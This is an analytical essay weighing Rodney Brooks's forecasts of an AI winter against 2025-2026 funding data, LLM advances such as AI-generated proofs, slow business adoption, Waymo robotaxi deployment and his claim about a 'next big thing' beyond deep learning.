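Even a general crisis might not bring capital expenditure back to its 2023 level. In 2025, the four companies' operations generated about $580 billion of cash before capital expenditure. Even without borrowing, they could in principle spend more on data centres than they did that year. AI companies that run at a loss would have no such cash to fall back on, and their failure would reduce the cloud companies' revenue. But for spending to fall by 79%, the four companies would probably have to decide that more data centres were not worth building. S&P Global similarly describes the turning point of an investment cycle as the moment when the return on the next investment no longer exceeds the cost of financing it.

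**An AI winter** requires a large fall in funding and a loss of interest, both lasting for years. The nearest thing to one in the funding figures is the third quarter of 2026, when global venture funding fell by 25% from the previous quarter and AI's share slipped to 64%. AI companies still raised $102 billion, according to Crunchbase data in International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026), and a record 27 companies raised $1 billion or more. The fall also came after a record first half, when global venture funding reached $510 billion, according to Riley's *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (2026).

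Investment is concentrated enough that a sudden fall is plausible. Rounds of $100 million or more took 87.5% of US venture funding in the first half of 2026, and Stanford and colleagues at PitchBook warn that relying on a single theme raises the risk of a broad correction if AI disappoints. Because so much of this funding goes to AI, an AI winter would now almost certainly cause a tech winter too, at least in venture funding.

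The figures for private investment and venture funding could soon fall sharply even while spending on AI continues to rise. By the middle of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Once they are listed, the money they raise will no longer count in either figure. Anthropic's latest round alone was worth $65 billion, though investors had committed $15 billion of that earlier.

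## Have his reasons held up, and what does he say now?

Brooks's doubts about the technology have held up poorly. His belief that businesses adopt new technology slowly has held up much better, though with some exceptions.

### Did LLMs stop improving?

In 2018 Brooks predicted a conversational agent that would avoid recognisable patterns and keep track of long-term context. In January 2024 he thought ChatGPT did only the first. The only memory it could update was the text of the current conversation, and he warned that long-term context "may be long term in coming".

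OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory feature that same year. It saves notes about the user and adds them to the text the model reads, but it doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he wrote that LLMs would need some form of episodic memory and probably continuous updating of the model itself, and that this work still had some way to go.

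Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding good results), sees a similar gap. He co-founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he thinks LLMs make up about a quarter of intelligence. But he also thinks researchers can eliminate "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones.

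So Brooks identified a real limitation, but LLMs have turned out to be able to do a great deal despite it.

His doubts about training have held up less well. In January 2025 Brooks wrote that feeding LLMs more data would probably not make them trustworthy, though their makers hoped it would. A year later he said that more training doesn't necessarily make things better but "boxing things in does", meaning surrounding an LLM with other software that checks or restricts its output.

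Models have kept improving quickly since then. By late 2026 the best ones often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. On 6 October, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026). The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is NP-hard, so almost certainly no fast algorithm can do it. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

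This is hard to reconcile with *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* (Brooks, 2025), in which he wrote that LLMs cannot reason and can only predict likely next words. He argued that they fool people the way a fast-talking con man does. That may be why people overrated ChatGPT in 2023, but it doesn't explain a correct proof of something no human had managed to prove.

Brooks could fairly reply that the proof came with some boxing in. OpenAI also released a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. In a Newsweek interview, *The Myth Buster*, he complained that LLMs "don't know what's true" and need grounding in reality, and a proof checker gives them some of that grounding in mathematics. But Lean can only accept or reject a proof, and an AI system still had to find it. More computing power seems to have helped too. Google DeepMind cited it as one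 reason its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above trend, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026).

A technical stall would have been the simplest route from Brooks's doubts to a winter, and it hasn't happened.

### Are coders and scientists on the way out?

These results don't refute Brooks's separate claim about jobs. In January 2025 he wrote that AI was not about to eliminate coding as a job or replace scientists or doctors, although their tasks might shift. He recalled that in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the main architects of deep learning, had told people to stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Just over eight years later, Brooks wrote, the world needed more radiologists than ever, and they were using deep learning as a tool.

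Programming is the hardest case for Brooks's argument, and he has changed his position on it. When he first tried ChatGPT, he wanted to adapt a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) to Apple's M1 chip. ChatGPT's answer included library functions with convincing names that did not exist. When he asked for the documentation, he got an apology. By January 2026 he was praising the "rapid evolution" of coding assistants and acknowledging their real progress, but he called programming a narrow field. The mathematical results later that year show that the progress was broader than he acknowledged.

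Still, AI can do much of the work in an occupation without replacing the people in it. Decrypt reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by October 2026, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The same can happen in research. In October, an internal Anthropic model produced a proof refuting two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened it for their paper *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (October 2026).

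Brooks's claim that these jobs were not about to disappear has therefore held for almost two years. This only modestly supports his wider view, because the models are now much better than the ones he was writing about. About one code change in eight at DeepMind already needs no human help, and that share could rise quickly.

### Has deployment been slow?

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (Brooks, 2026), published in August, he separates four processes that he thinks people confuse:

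- A new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer.
- Hype can go from almost nothing to daily coverage in the business press very quickly.
- Software typically takes twenty years or more to reach use at scale, and hardware takes longer.
- A technology needs fifty years or more to reshape an economy.

His main example for software is Linux, the free operating system. Development began in 1991, and every computer science graduate student had heard of it within five years, but Microsoft didn't adopt it until 2012. Brooks points out that copying software costs nothing, but companies still have to change how they work, and many prefer to see how it goes for others first. His 2025 scorecard describes an even slower change, the replacement of the internet's old addressing system, IPv4. Engineers meant to replace it by about 2003,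 but IPv4 still carried over half of all traffic in 2024.

Business surveys from 2026 mostly fit this picture. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, and that share had not grown. (It can exceed the Census Bureau's figure because the two surveys cover different companies.)

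ChatGPT is four years old. If a quarter of businesses took up AI in that time and the rest followed at the same pace, all of them would be using it after 16 years. This estimate is crude, because some firms used other kinds of AI before 2022 and adoption rarely follows a straight line, but it is fairly close to Brooks's twenty years.

Individuals have adopted AI much faster. More than a billion people use it, and if that counts as deployment at scale, LLMs reached it in a fifth of the time Brooks considers typical. He doesn't say which measure he means, but his argument about companies reorganising their work suggests he would look at businesses. That is probably the better measure for investors, because many individuals use AI for free.

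Slow adoption hurts investors only if they have paid for fast adoption. The spending plans for 2027 suggest that many have.

### What about robotaxis?

Self-driving taxis are the best evidence for Brooks's view, but also the most awkward exception to it. In 2018 he predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo served five metropolitan areas at the end of 2025 and promised to add five more in 2026. It would then have to grow fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong, so in July 2026 Brooks marked the prediction as correct, eighteen months early. He noted that Waymo had pulled its cars off freeways in May after several safety incidents.

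Brooks had also predicted that no driverless taxi service would pick up and drop off passengers wherever they liked in a major city before 2032. In January 2025 he admitted that Waymo already offered something that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco. He didn't count it as a miss, because remote staff sometimes help the cars and the cars don't stop in some places where human drivers would, though a passenger might reasonably disagree with him.

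The remote help does matter for costs, as a power cut in San Francisco showed on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars are supposed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a human. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and sent so many requests at once that the staff fell behind and stationary cars blocked junctions. Cruise's case for cheap remote help had depended on requests not arriving together, as these did. Waymo said it would update the cars to handle outages more decisively.

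Brooks also admits that he did not foresee how quickly launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would grow. The rocket had flown 46 times when he made his predictions, and he counted 582 launches eight years later, a growth rate of about 38% a year. On his account, rockets should spread more slowly than software because they are hardware.

### What does Brooks say now?

Brooks has kept predicting that investors will lose money, but he has said less about a winter. In the AI section of his January 2025 scorecard, he attacked the hype about LLMs at length but didn't repeat the warning. He described the underlying research as steady progress and "business as usual", which he meant as praise. He expected venture capitalists to hurt the growth of pension funds, which supply much of their money. He was harsher about humanoid robots, predicting that the enthusiasm would fade and that the billions of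 dollars invested in those companies would disappear.

In May 2025 Brooks extended the point about money to both technologies. Some start-ups had valuations in the billions before they had shipped a product, and he wrote that people would "come to regret how much capital they have spent". This is the closest he has come since January 2024 to forecasting a bust in LLMs, but it is a weaker claim than predicting an AI winter, because investors can regret what they paid for one group of companies while other investors keep funding the field.

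Brooks didn't mention a winter in his 2026 scorecard. He wrote that AI and robotics were at "peak popular hype", that this was the craziest cycle he had seen in fifty years, and that the next decade's results might not justify the massive investments. Yet two years earlier he had seen possible signs that LLMs were already past their peak.

The two statements could both be true if one wave of hype faded and a larger one followed. Brooks described something like this in August 2026, when he said that no buses in San Francisco carried advertisements for AI agents in mid-2025, but a year later almost every AI advertisement on them was about agents. On this account, a new fashion can arrive before disappointment with the last one drives funding away, which makes the start of a winter very hard to predict from the level of hype.

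In 2025 Brooks made five new predictions about what would happen by the start of 2036, which he now reviews alongside the old ones. This was an obvious opportunity to turn the warning into a proper forecast, but none of the five is about funding. In the one about LLMs, he expects that useful LLMs will need to explain which data led to which output, and that companies will compete over the mechanisms that keep LLMs boxed in.

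He may have left it out deliberately. In the 2026 scorecard, Brooks recalls that he almost predicted in 2018 that Bitcoin would fall to $200, but decided against it because the market already made no sense to him. He now tells himself to make predictions only in fields he knows something about. He doesn't apply this lesson to AI investment, but it fits, since a winter depends on investors at least as much as on engineers.

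In July 2026 he retired the long tables but promised to keep writing yearly reviews. In his latest essay, *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does* (Brooks, 2026), published on 8 November, he credits neural networks and reinforcement learning with "tremendous success after success". He compares them to steam power, which people first used at scale in 1712 to pump water out of coal mines. For nearly two centuries engineers found new uses for it, including factories, railways, ships and electricity generation. Around 1900 steam stopped being the best answer to new problems, though steam turbines still generate much of our electricity.

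Brooks thinks current machine learning may also reach its limits, and says nobody knows when. He concludes that researchers should start on its successors now, because new technologies take decades to become practical. This is good advice whether or not a winter is coming, but it is much less urgent than "Get your thick coats now." If machine learning follows the path of steam power, it could go on transforming the economy for generations, and Brooks gives no reason in the essay to expect it to fail soon.

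### Did he predict the "next big thing"?

In 2018, Brooks predicted a "next big thing" beyond deep learning. He says LLMs fulfilled that prediction, and he often cites it as evidence that he understands the field's timing. He had also said that somebody had already published papers about it, and the key paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, had appeared in June 2017. Hiltzik accepted Brooks's claim in the Los Angeles Times column.

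A commenter on Hacker News (2025), a discussion site popular with programmers, called the claim "clearly false". The commenter argued that LLMs are deep learning on a larger scale, so the field had not moved beyond it. The commenter also suspected that Brooks had been hoping for symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and concepts. This was a fairly good guess, since Brooks says that in January 2023 he thought the next big thing might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines deep learning with symbolic AI.

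Brooks's later posts support the critic on the technical point. In May 2025 he wrote that generative AI relies on deep learning. In August 2026 he presented LLMs as the latest stage of research running from the first model neurons of 1943 through the deep networks of 2012.

Brooks replies that he never claimed to know what the invention would be. He says he was forecasting how quickly research ideas, hype, deployment and economic change would each proceed. He had "no idea it would be LLMs", and he admits he was lucky that the date turned out to be 2023.

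This answers anyone who thinks he claimed to foresee ChatGPT, but it doesn't answer the critic. You can't judge how quickly something arrived without knowing what counts as its arrival, and "beyond deep learning" was part of the description. His best defence is probably his wording from January 2022, which the blog New Savanna (2022) reprinted. He said then that the next big thing would replace deep learning "as the go to hot topic in AI". LLMs did that, since people who had talked about deep learning in 2018 were talking about LLMs by 2023. On this reading the prediction came true, but it was a prediction about fashion, which is much easier to satisfy.

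If the phrase means a technique that supersedes deep learning, the prediction isn't false yet, because its deadline is 2027. But Brooks no longer expects it to come true in that sense. One of his five new predictions is that researchers will explore several alternatives to today's neural networks and that no clear winner will emerge by 2036.
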